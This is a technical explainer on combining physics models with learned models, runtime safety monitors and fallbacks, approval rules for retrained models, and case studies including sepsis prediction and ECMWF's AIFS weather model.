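| None | 606 K | 6 K too low |
| Any size | 576 K | 36 K too low |
| Up to 5 K either way | 601 K | 11 K too low |
| Upwards only, up to 5 K | 606 K | 6 K too low |

If the engineers cap the correction at B, the hybrid's error cannot exceed the physics model's error plus B. Here that limit is 6 + 5 = 11 K, which is still above the tolerance of 5 K. Since low predictions are the dangerous ones, the engineers could allow only upward corrections in transients, but the pumps would then run too fast whenever the heat balance already predicts too high.

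A Gaussian process can limit the correction without a cap. If its prior mean is zero, the correction usually fades towards zero far from the data, leaving the physical model's estimate. Its uncertainty estimate also grows there, as Wu and colleagues illustrate.

### Hybrids in a reactor code

Nuclear engineers have tested residual models on critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which a boiling surface suddenly loses much of its cooling. Overestimating it is dangerous because the fuel then looks further from the limit than it is. In *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built three networks into CTF, a code that simulates coolant in reactor cores. One network predicts the critical heat flux directly, and the other two correct the Biasi and Bowring formulas, which engineers fitted to experiments.

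The test set held 2,458 measurements that were not used in training. The mean errors below exclude each model's 12 largest errors. All the figures exclude simulations that failed to converge, which were fewer than 10 per cent of the total.

| Model | Mean error | Largest error | Cases more than 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi formula | 20.6% | 4,630% | 34.2% |
| Bowring formula | 9.0% | 109% | 31.1% |
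| Learned model alone | 3.3% | 68% | 4.3% |
| Biasi hybrid | 5.5% | 4,446% | 10.5% |
| Bowring hybrid | 2.9% | 607% | 3.2% |

Both hybrids were much more accurate than their formulas on average, but the Biasi hybrid still had a very large error that came from its formula. Furlong and colleagues attribute the formula's erratic results to cases outside its range of validity. The learned model alone did not use a formula, and its largest error was far smaller than the Biasi hybrid's.

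The Bowring hybrid did not cap the network's correction, and its largest error was more than five times the formula's largest. In that case the network therefore probably added about five times the measured value or more. The hybrid still had the lowest average error of the five models, so an engineer choosing by that measure would have picked it.

In a separate series of 224 experiments, the Biasi hybrid did best, with a mean error of 3.6 per cent against 7.8 per cent for the learned model alone. On their own, the formulas, mainly Biasi's, gave a critical heat flux of zero in 18 cases. Neither hybrid was more than 25 per cent off in any case, so the network apparently supplied most of the value where the formula had failed, which a tight cap on the network's contribution would have prevented.

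Neither test provides much evidence about extrapolation, because all 224 experiments and all but 66 of the 2,458 measurements fell within the range of the training data.

The physics helps most when data are scarce. An earlier study by Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, used only cases where both formulas are valid. It trained ensembles of 20 networks on 7,350 measurements, then on only nine.

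| Model | Mean error, 7,350 measurements | Mean error, 9 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Learned ensemble alone | 1.9% | 35.4% |
| Biasi hybrid | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Bowring hybrid | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The formulas alone had mean errors of 6.9 and 6.8 per cent, so most of the hybrids' accuracy with nine measurements came from the formulas. The invented plant has 26 logged transients, so it is closer to this case than to the one with thousands of measurements.

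The hybrids trained on nine points were overconfident. The Biasi ensemble's predictions had an average spread of 1.9 per cent but a mean error of 6.1 per cent. One likely reason is that all 20 members share the same formula and its errors. With a Bayesian neural network instead of an ensemble, the Biasi hybrid's mean error was 9.6 per cent, worse than the formula alone, yet its estimated uncertainty was lower than that of the other two Bayesian models.

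### Building in constraints

Engineers can also make a learned model obey known physics. One way is to add a penalty during training:

loss = average squared prediction error + w × average squared violation

For the cooling loop, the violation could be the energy missing from the predicted heat balance, and the weight w sets how heavily it counts in training. The penalty pushes the network's predictions toward conserving energy in the training examples but does not guarantee conservation elsewhere.

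A hard constraint holds for every input. The peak over the next ten minutes cannot be lower than the temperature now, so the engineers could have the network produce a number z and calculate

predicted peak = current temperature + ln(1 + e^z)

The added term is always positive, which rules out absurd predictions but not plausible errors. If the loop is at 585 K and will peak at 602 K, a prediction of 590 K satisfies the constraint but is 12 K too low.

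Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, combined a training penalty with a conventional model. Their network estimates the effects of convection, the rising and sinking of air in clouds and storms, which are too small for a climate model's grid. They trained it on data from one climate model and used it in another, so some of its inputs were unfamiliar. The network also predicts its own error, and where it expects a large one, the software gives more weight to the conventional scheme:

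output = λ × network + (1 − λ) × conventional scheme

Several of these mixtures performed better than the conventional scheme alone, for example on rainfall statistics, and the simulations stayed stable for 20 years. Versions using only the network were also stable, so the mixing did not cause the stability. Heuer and colleagues attribute it to the noise they added to the inputs during training. They attribute the better accuracy to the mixing and the better conservation to the penalty.

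### Switching to a fallback

The Simplex architecture leaves the learned controller unchanged and limits when it can act. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that can keep the system safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. At each step, the decision module checks whether the high-performance controller's action could lead somewhere unsafe. If so, the simpler controller takes over until the system is safe and stable again.

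The monitor has to hand over control while the fallback can still recover the system. Suppose the example loop shuts down at 620 K and can heat up by 3 K a minute. The monitor checks the temperature every minute, and the pumps take two minutes to reach full flow. The loop could therefore warm by 9 K in the three minutes between the last check that raised no alarm and full pump flow. Allowing another 2 K for thermocouple error, the monitor has to switch at 620 − 9 − 2 = 609 K.

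If the monitor checked only when the model makes a prediction, every ten minutes, it would have to switch to the fallback at 620 − 36 − 2 = 582 K. That is below the loop's usual temperature of about 600 K, so the fallback would run all the time.

Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Unlike shadow mode, Simplex lets engineers observe the effects of the new controller's own actions, but not in the most dangerous states, because the fallback takes over before the system reaches them.

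Aerospace engineers call this approach run-time assurance. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites research on its use in flight control and spacecraft, and says that civil aviation guidance also places learned components behind independently designed monitors. The authors work for a company that builds such a system. Several parts of their own proposal for controlling a small reactor are still at the research stage.

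*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tests a Simplex design that calculates some of the fallback's limits in advance and finishes the calculation during operation. This allows a less cautious switching point without much computing. In three path-following runs, the system stayed within its limit of 1 m to either side of the path. The fallback took over three times, for about a second at most. By the zero-failure rule, three successful runs rule out only a failure rate above 63 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

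*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) proposes a monitor for a set of specialised models, such as one for dry roads and one for slippery roads. If none of them fits the conditions, the monitor requests the fallback. This design is untested, and the paper calls its driving scenario a hypothesis.

### Sending difficult cases to a slower model

Where there is time, a simulation code can take over instead of a simple controller. Baral, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *XRePIT*, did this for simulations of air moving between a hot wall and a cold one:

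1. The simulation code calculates a short stretch, for example ten time steps, and the network trains on the last three.
2. The network predicts the following steps, each from its own previous output.
3. After each prediction, the software measures how far the predicted flow violates conservation of mass, relative to a reference value from the start of the run.
4. When that ratio passes a threshold, the software corrects the flow so that it conserves mass and returns to the code.

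An earlier version of the method set the threshold at five times the reference value. The new version ran up to 2.91 times as fast as the code alone and remained stable over 10,000 steps, with relative errors of a few thousandths. These errors were measured against the code's results, so they don't show how closely the method matches the behavior of real air.

The speed depends on how many steps the network can run before the code has to take over. Suppose each step takes the code 1 second and the network 0.05 seconds, and each retraining takes 5 seconds. If the network runs 40 steps after every ten by the code, 50 steps take 10 + 2 + 5 = 17 seconds, compared with 50 for the code alone. If the network runs only five, 15 steps take 15.25 seconds, compared with 15 for the code alone.

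Baral and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed reference value may not work when the regime changes sharply, which is when the cooling-loop model fails. Checking mass alone would also miss that model's error, because a predicted flow can conserve mass and still have the wrong temperature. Baral and colleagues suggest checking momentum and energy next.

*Toward Digital Twins in 3D IC Packaging* (Datta, Sharif and Banad, 2026) proposes a broader rule for monitoring stacked computer chips. A detailed simulation takes over from the learned model if the model's uncertainty passes a limit, or if its prediction violates a conservation law by too much or conflicts with a sensor reading. The rule is a concept without test results.

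For the cooling loop, the limits might be an ensemble spread of 3 K, a heat balance error of 5 per cent, and a 5 K difference from the last measured peak. None would be enough alone, since all the models in an ensemble can predict the same wrong peak, and the actual peak is measured only after the prediction has been used to set the pumps. If the simulation code takes an hour to run, it can check tomorrow's load plan but is too slow to help with the next ten minutes. The fixed rule would have to run the pumps until the code finished.

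### How much a monitor catches

Suppose the invented model fails in 2 per cent of hours. A monitor catches 90 per cent of those failures but also raises false alarms in 5 per cent of the good hours. Over 1,000 hours, this gives:

| | Alarm, so the fallback runs | No alarm, so the model runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would fail | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Model would work | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

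Undetected failures fall from 2 per cent of hours to 0.2 per cent, and the fallback runs in 6.7 per cent of hours. Nearly three-quarters of the fallback's hours are unnecessary, because the model works far more often than it fails.

The fallback costs £1,200 an hour, or £80,400 for 67 hours, and a failed prediction costs £2,500 on average. If each bad hour contains one failed prediction, the monitor prevents £45,000 of losses, which is less than the fallback costs. If all six predictions in each bad hour fail, it prevents £270,000 of losses. Where a failure could injure someone, the engineers would look first at the two bad hours that the monitor missed.

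A monitor does not make up for a bad model. If the model failed in 10 per cent of hours, the same monitor would miss the failure in 1 per cent of all hours, and the fallback would run in 13.5 per cent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats run-time assurance as a complement to testing before deployment.

### Who checks the monitor?

The engineers also need evidence for the 90 per cent figure. By the zero-failure rule, the monitor must catch 29 failures in a row before they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 90 per cent. At 20 failures per 1,000 hours, that takes about two months. To claim at least 99 per cent with the same confidence, they need 299 catches in a row, which takes about 20 months. They can test faster on recorded failures, but those may not resemble future ones.

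The National Academies see the same difficulty with novelty detectors, which warn that an input is unlike the training data. Engineers can test such a detector only on the kinds of novelty they have thought of, and before deployment they cannot check whether these represent what will occur. A detector may also use learned components that make their own errors.

A monitor can be much simpler than the model. Engineers can thoroughly test a switch that checks whether the heat load is changing faster than 2 per cent a minute. But a simple monitor covers only the failures its designers expected. This switch would not detect scale building up in the heat exchanger, so the plant also needs its independent temperature limit.

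A more serious objection is that the monitor may fail when the model does. Suppose a quarter of the model's failures come from a faulty flow meter that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of them. It then misses the 5 hours of failure caused by the meter and 1.5 of the other 15. Undetected failure rises from 0.2 to 0.65 per cent of hours, more than three times the original estimate.

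The model's own confidence is a particularly weak check. Grosvenor and colleagues accept it as useful evidence but not as an independent check, because the model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Heuer and colleagues say a separate novelty detector might be more reliable than their network's estimate of its own error, though harder to use.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors for the backup, since identical copies can share a design fault. Even then, *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* warns that separating components in a diagram does not prove they are independent. Engineers also have to check whether the components share power supplies, processors, communication links or timing. In the cooling loop, a separate thermocouple would help little if both instruments lost power together.

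### Repeated switching

A monitor with a single threshold can switch back and forth between the model and the fallback. At 609 K the fallback sets the pumps to full flow, and the loop cools to 608 K. The model then takes over again and slows the pumps, and the temperature climbs back to 609 K. This switching wears out the pumps and can make the system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own.

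In a simplified example, let a be the loop's deviation from its intended temperature and b its deviation from the intended flow, in suitable units. At each step, the model changes (a, b) to (2b, 0), while the fallback changes it to (0, 2a). Either controller alone removes any disturbance in two steps. But if they alternate, starting with the model, a disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling at each step.

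The remedy in this example is to keep each controller in charge for at least two steps. In the plant, the engineers could switch to the fallback at 609 K and return control to the learned controller only after the loop has stayed below 603 K for 20 minutes. The fallback would then run for longer, and the 6.7 per cent does not include this extra time. Waiting cannot help if the learned controller is itself unstable, a risk that the National Academies note with neural-network controllers.

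### Requalifying the combination

Both parts of a hybrid, the physics model and the learned network, can go out of date. Aging materials change the physics, and new operating conditions move the data away from what the network learned. Datta and colleagues call this a dual-maintenance burden.

Improving one part of a hybrid model can make its predictions worse. Suppose the heat balance always gives a result 3 K too high, and the network has learned to subtract 3 K. If an engineer then corrects the heat balance, the network will still subtract 3 K, and the hybrid will predict 3 K too low.

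The engineers therefore have to retrain the correction and requalify the hybrid as a single model whenever they change the physics model. They also have to retest the monitor, because they set its thresholds using the old hybrid's errors.

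## What must a retrained model show before it returns to operation?

Retraining can fix a model in one regime and make it worse in another, so showing that the old fault is gone isn't enough. Each kind of evidence in the table guards against a different mistake.

| Evidence | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The cause of the failure | The engineers retrain on data with the same fault |
| New data from the failed regime | The engineers can neither repair the model there nor test the repair |
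| Test data that nobody has used for training or tuning | The score is too high |
| Results from every regime that used to pass | A gain in transients hides a loss in steady running |
| A new shadow run | Faults in live inputs or timing first appear in operation |
| A tested way back to the old version | The new model fails and the old one no longer runs |
| A named approver | Everyone assumes that somebody else checked |

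The engineers need to know the cause first so that they can decide which data to collect. In the hypothetical plant, the cooling-loop model would have learned the same flattened peaks from another year of ten-minute averages.

The plant's 26 logged transients are too few for both training and testing. If the engineers train the model on 16 and it predicts the other 10 correctly, they can only claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than 26 per cent of transients, so they will probably have to stage more transients.

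To check whether the candidate fails more often in steady running, the engineers run both models on the same 10,000 steady cases. In 40 cases only the candidate misses the tolerance, and in 30 only the old model does. The candidate's failure rate is therefore 0.1 percentage points higher, with a standard error of √70 / 10,000, or 0.084 points. The engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true increase is below 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.084 = 0.24 points. If they decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 0.25 points (the non-inferiority margin), the candidate passes.

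If the candidate fails on four of 1,000 cases and the current model on three, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.54 points, which exceeds the margin, so the candidate is rejected. A test for a significant difference would have found none at either sample size, but with 1,000 cases it could easily have missed a loss larger than the margin.

To return to the old model, the plant needs a saved copy and the software that supplies the model's inputs. If the old model needs ten-minute averages and the plant has removed the software that calculates them, the copy is useless. The engineers should practise switching back before the new model goes live. During transients they would switch to the fixed rule instead, because the old model failed in those conditions.

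The independent approver needs the authority to refuse the model. The approver also needs to know how many earlier candidates failed, because passing a test on the twentieth attempt is weaker evidence than passing on the first.

### Errors that build up over many updates

Suppose an approval test passes 5 per cent of bad updates. If developers propose 20 bad updates, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If only five of the 20 are bad, the chance is 23 per cent, but the approver doesn't know how many are bad.

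A stricter test reduces the risk. If the engineers allow each of the 20 updates a 0.25 per cent chance of wrongful approval, the chance of wrongly approving any of them is at most 5 per cent. Under the zero-failure rule, the plant then has to collect about 6/p failure-free cases for each test instead of 3/p. More good updates will also fail a stricter test.

Small losses in performance can add up over successive updates even when every test result is correct. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates can lose ten points while each stays within the limit. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which happens when a slightly worse drug passes a trial and becomes the standard for judging the next.

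*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several policies for approving updates automatically. Most policies required evidence that an update improved either sensitivity or specificity without lowering the other by more than 5 points.

In one simulation, each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other. The measure that fell alternated from version to version, so every two updates left the model worse on both. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version.

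| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each candidate with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing it with the first version prevented that, but let later updates lose earlier improvements. Only the policy in the last row handled both problems well. Its error budget divides a fixed allowance among the tests, which limits the expected number of bad approvals, here to 0.2 in any 15 rounds. A variant that increases the allowance when a version proves clearly better gave almost the same results.

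This caution delays improvement. When the simulated developer retrained a model on a growing set of data, the model ended with a sensitivity of 95 or 96 per cent under every policy that allowed updates. But its average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5 per cent under the error budget, compared with 92.2 per cent when every update was approved. The first version, left unchanged, stayed at 57.4 per cent.

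Feng and colleagues found that the budget could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. At a plant that retrains its model twice a year, a person could reasonably approve every update.

### When conditions keep changing

The error budget assumes that a version that is better now will stay better. In one simulation, the versions' performance rose and fell at different times, so bad updates sometimes looked better than the current model. The budgeted policy averaged a sensitivity of 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for never updating. A cooling-loop model retrained on winter data could likewise beat the current model in a February comparison and perform badly in July.

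Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes running several approval policies at once and shifting weight towards those that work. Some approve quickly, some cautiously, and one always abstains. After each round, the software scores every policy on newly labelled cases and updates its weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λL)

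Here L is the policy's average loss and λ sets how fast the weights change. With λ = 1.6, about the average in the simulations, two policies that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.4 would change to weights of 62 and 38 per cent.

Abstaining incurs a fixed loss, which in the cooling loop would be the electricity used to run the pumps at full flow. Feng proves that the expected average loss can stay below that fixed loss plus a chosen margin if conditions change by no more than a known amount between rounds.

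In four simulations, a mixture of 12 policies did at least as well as the best of four fixed policies, although which fixed policy was best varied. Feng also used ten years of intensive-care records to simulate a developer who, every quarter, retrained a model that predicts deaths. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update would have given an average loss of 0.075, and the mixture came close, at about 0.08. The dataset's dates were randomly shifted by up to a year to protect patients' privacy, which may have hidden some of the changes.

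The method needs correct labels in every round. Its guarantee covers only the average loss, so the model could still fail in a rare regime. The method would also be awkward for a named approver, because the model in service is a blend of versions whose proportions keep changing.

### Reusing test data

A test set becomes less useful each time developers use a score from it to decide what to try next. Suppose the invented plant keeps 100 staged transients for testing, and its engineers build 20 candidates that are all truly adequate in 80 per cent of transients. Each score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best score would average about 87.5 per cent.

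The excess would be smaller in practice, because a set of easy transients raises every candidate's score together. But the winner's score would still be too high, for the same reason that Ma and Zhao found that surrogates overestimate the designs chosen with them.

The safest remedy is to collect new data for each approval. Feng and colleagues' error guarantees depend on testing each update only on data collected after the developer proposed it. They also mention methods from machine learning competitions, where entrants submit one model after another to the same test. Those methods cannot assess an update that uses a previously unmeasured input. If the plant installs a second flow meter, for example, the old test transients will contain no readings from it.

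If new transients are expensive to produce, the approver could keep a set of them secret, tell the developers only whether a candidate passed, and replace the set after a few attempts.

### Automatic promotion on a thermal-hydraulic loop

*Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) tests automatic model replacement on recordings from an experimental loop that imitates a pressurised-water reactor. The model uses the last 60 seconds of data to predict 77 temperatures, pressures and flow rates over the next ten seconds.

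The model was trained on normal operation, power reductions and a station blackout. Two transients from outside those conditions were then played back. In one, a heat pipe removed extra heat from the upper part of the reactor. In the other, power and flow followed a schedule that was not in the training data.

When errors stayed high, the software trained new models, called challengers, on both old and recent data. A challenger could replace the current model only if it reduced the average error by at least 0.02 without worsening any of five other measures, such as the size of the largest errors. In the most elaborate version, five language-model agents reviewed every step and could recommend or veto a change, but a challenger still had to pass the fixed tests.

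| Method | Average error | Share of predictions above the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Scheduled background retraining | 6.96 | 54.1% |
| Updates under fixed rules | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Background retraining with five agents reviewing every step | 5.72 | 35.8% |

The version with five agents made 13 promotions in six runs (three runs per transient). In one run, the first promotion cut the validation error from 8.60 to 5.64, and a later one cut it from 4.74 to 3.16. Retraining alone achieved little, which suggests that the way the software chose and tested challengers mattered.

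It is less clear that the agents helped. The improvement over no updates was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals for the different updating methods overlapped, and there were only two transients. The average error also combines temperatures, pressures and flow rates, so it has no unit and gives more weight to quantities with large numerical values.

Lim and colleagues then checked whether the final models had become worse in the original conditions. The average error there fell from 2.91 to 1.96, although the error rose for some individual quantities. This is good evidence that the models had not forgotten their earlier training, but retraining had reused records from those conditions, so this was not a test on unseen data.

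The rules for reverting to an earlier model were weaker than those for promoting a new one. The software returned to the last stable model if predictions were not finite numbers or if too many fell outside plausible limits. Lim and colleagues had designed a third trigger, for persistently large errors, but switched it off for these tests. A model with plausible but badly wrong predictions could therefore have stayed in service until a challenger beat it. The invented cooling-loop model, whose worst predictions were 12 K too low, would not have set off either active trigger.

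### Separate decisions about the new and old models

A retrained model's failure does not show that the old model is still safe to use. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) proposes judging the retrained model and the old one separately. Its framework was designed for medical models, partly to support the US Food and Drug Administration's change-control plans, which let manufacturers make agreed changes without a new application.

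The preprint gives example rules for four possible decisions about a candidate:

| Decision | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Reject | Overall performance or any safety measure is below its floor |
| Clinical review | Performance is just above the floor, or has fallen too far below a fixed reference |
| Conditional approval | The data have shifted slightly, or a score that includes fairness is too low |
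| Approve | Performance is close to the fixed reference and no worse than the previous version's, with no concern about data or fairness |

A separate alarm covers the model already in service. A drop in that model's performance or a large change in the data can trigger it.

The fixed reference protects against bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over successive versions. Suppose the cooling-loop engineers set the reference at 98 per cent adequate predictions and allow a loss of one point. A version at 97.2 per cent could pass, but a successor at 96.4 per cent would go to review, even though it is less than one point worse than its predecessor.

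In the preprint, Afdideh and colleagues demonstrated the framework on a sepsis model that they retrained over 11 rounds. Of 20,336 patient records from one hospital, they reserved 4,067 as a fixed test set and never used them for training or tuning. Eight rounds ended in approval, one in conditional approval and one in clinical review. The framework rejected the candidate in the last round because its sensitivity was 42.8 per cent, below the minimum of 65 per cent.

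The alarm for the model in service also sounded in that round, which left no version fit to use. A hospital in that position needs a fallback that depends on neither version, such as its ordinary procedure for recognising sepsis.

The demonstration used historical records and illustrative thresholds, so it shows that the rules can be carried out, not that they improve care. Repeated use also weakens the fixed test set, as it does any test set, and the set may come to resemble current patients less. The framework partly addresses this by testing each version on recent data before adding those data to the training set. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, AEGIS supports decisions but is not an approval authority, so the manufacturer is still responsible for those decisions.

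### Records that the model has altered

Once a model is in use, it affects the records on which its successor will train. Suppose that before the invented plant had an overheating alarm, 90 of every 100 very large load jumps overheated the loop. With the alarm in use, operators prevent 81 of those 90. The engineers then retrain the alarm on 100 jumps from before its introduction and 400 from afterwards:

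| Records | Load jumps | Overheated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 100 | 90 |
| With the alarm | 400 | 36 |
| All training records | 500 | 126 |

The risk in the combined records is about 25 per cent. If the alarm sounds only when the predicted risk exceeds 50 per cent, the retrained model will no longer warn of these jumps. Operators who depend on it will stop preventing the overheating, and the risk will return to 90 per cent.

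Using the model can also make its false alarms look correct. Researchers often define sepsis partly by what doctors do, such as ordering a culture and giving antibiotics. If a false alert prompts a doctor to do both, and the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the patient may be recorded as a sepsis case. A model retrained on these records would then learn to repeat the false alarm.

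For some products, the true outcome may be impossible to recover. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer, whose result is likely to change what patients and doctors do next.

The plant's engineers can do better by estimating the prevented peaks, as they would for a shadow log. They can also give the model every action taken after a warning as an input, so that it can tell whether a jump was harmless on its own or only because the operators acted. This would be harder in a hospital, because a nurse who checks a patient more often after an alert may not record the extra checks.

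### The two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.63 in an external validation at the University of Michigan, published in 2021. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version may have performed poorly because it used antibiotics as an input, relied on unsuitable labels and did not transfer well between hospitals. Epic designed version 2, released in 2022, to address these problems, and each health system can tune it on its own past patients.

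Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned version 2 before using it. Staff received alerts from version 2 while version 1 ran silently on the same patients. The ranges below cover the four systems.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

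Version 2 did better at every site, but it still missed four in ten sepsis cases at this setting, and about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Improvement over the old version is therefore not enough to show that a hospital should use the new one.

The model's performance also varied between sites. To find 60 per cent of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A threshold that works at one hospital may miss many more patients at another, so each site has to approve its own.

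The results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour in hospital, before a blood count was available, because version 2 is unreliable then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 per cent. Early warning is hard for any model in such cases, but a hospital needs to know that version 2 will not cover them.

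Performance before staff suspect sepsis matters most, because an earlier study at Michigan found version 1 no better than chance in that period. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.80 at Michigan when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The two studies used different methods, but this is encouraging evidence that version 2 does more than flag patients whom staff already suspect of having sepsis.

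However, all of these data date from after version 2 went live. Its alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make version 2 look more accurate. This could also exaggerate the gap between the versions, since staff did not see version 1's alerts.

Wong and colleagues expect little distortion because sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels and staff were already receiving alerts from version 1. But the overall rate could stay the same even if different patients were counted. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

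Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023, then ran it unchanged on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the same general definition of sepsis as in the four-system study. Hiding the scores makes it less likely that version 2's good results came mainly from the effects of its own alerts.

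In the silent run, the model also performed worse on patients admitted from the emergency department. Its AUROC was 0.75 for these patients, who accounted for nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases, and 0.92 for emergency visits that ended without admission. Those visits made up about two-thirds of the encounters, and sepsis was rare among them. A hospital that wants alerts mainly for admitted patients should base its decision on the lower figure.

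Dutta and colleagues also found that the same scores gave an AUROC of 0.94 under a definition based on a US hospital quality measure, but 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that chooses the definition after seeing the results can make the same model look better or worse, so the approver should agree the definition as part of the pass mark before the run begins.

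## What happens when a simulation code and a learned model are updated together?

A learned model can perform worse after an improvement to the simulation code that supplies its inputs. This happened in tests at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) before an upgrade in May 2026. ECMWF runs a simulation code, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), alongside a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

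Each forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. IFS produces the analysis by combining its own previous short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, buoys and ground stations (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS starts from the same analysis. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). It then uses that prediction as an input and repeats the step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

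AIFS also learns from IFS. Its developers first train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with the 2016 version of IFS. They then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data) on more recent analyses, which resemble the ones it will receive in operation. ECMWF also scores many of the forecasts against IFS analyses. A new version of IFS can therefore change both the model's inputs and the analyses used to score its forecasts.

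### From experiment to operation

AIFS ran four times a day as a pre-operational test from October 2023. ECMWF published the forecasts, so anyone could have acted on them, unlike in shadow mode. The single forecast became operational on 25 February 2025, with round-the-clock support. An ensemble version followed on 1 July, according to ECMWF (2025). It makes 51 forecasts with slight variations to show the range of possible weather.

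Both versions entered operation with faults. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, compared the ensemble with its IFS counterpart over a year. AIFS ENS was up to 25 per cent better at forecasting conditions higher in the atmosphere but worse at forecasting wind near the ground. After day seven, it also sometimes predicted unrealistically low temperatures in high places and around the Red Sea.

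The single forecast kept predicting rain at the same points, including one in the Fens in England, even under clear skies. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* attributes this to soil moisture having too much weight in training. The developers cut the weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. Moldovan and colleagues report that the retrained model, version 1.1, entered service in August 2025, though ECMWF's list of issues gives July.

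### The parallel run and the scorecards

Before the 2026 upgrade, ECMWF ran the old and new pairs of systems in parallel. The old pair was IFS Cycle 49r1 (a cycle is a version of IFS) and AIFS version 1, and the new pair was IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS version 2 (Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues, 2026, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*). Users could download the new forecasts to test their own software, but ECMWF prohibited their use in operational services. The test was therefore more open than shadow mode, although no decision was supposed to depend on it.

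ECMWF's researchers compare the old and new versions on a scorecard, a grid of coloured cells that each show whether the new version is better or worse for one variable, region, lead time (how far ahead the forecast is) and type of score. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for version 2 of the single forecast covers 11 regions and ten lead times, so each variable has 110 cells for each score. Even if the two versions were equally good, five or six of those cells would appear significant at the 95 per cent level by chance. A block of neighbouring red cells is a stronger warning than a few scattered ones but not conclusive, because forecasts for neighbouring days and overlapping regions tend to fail together.

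One version rarely scores better than another on every measure. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, by Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, reports that the new cycle improved forecasts of some tropical temperatures and winds by up to 7 per cent. For the sake of these gains, ECMWF accepted forecasts that were roughly 2 per cent worse for humidity at a height of about 10 km and 1 to 2 per cent worse for tropical temperature near the ground.

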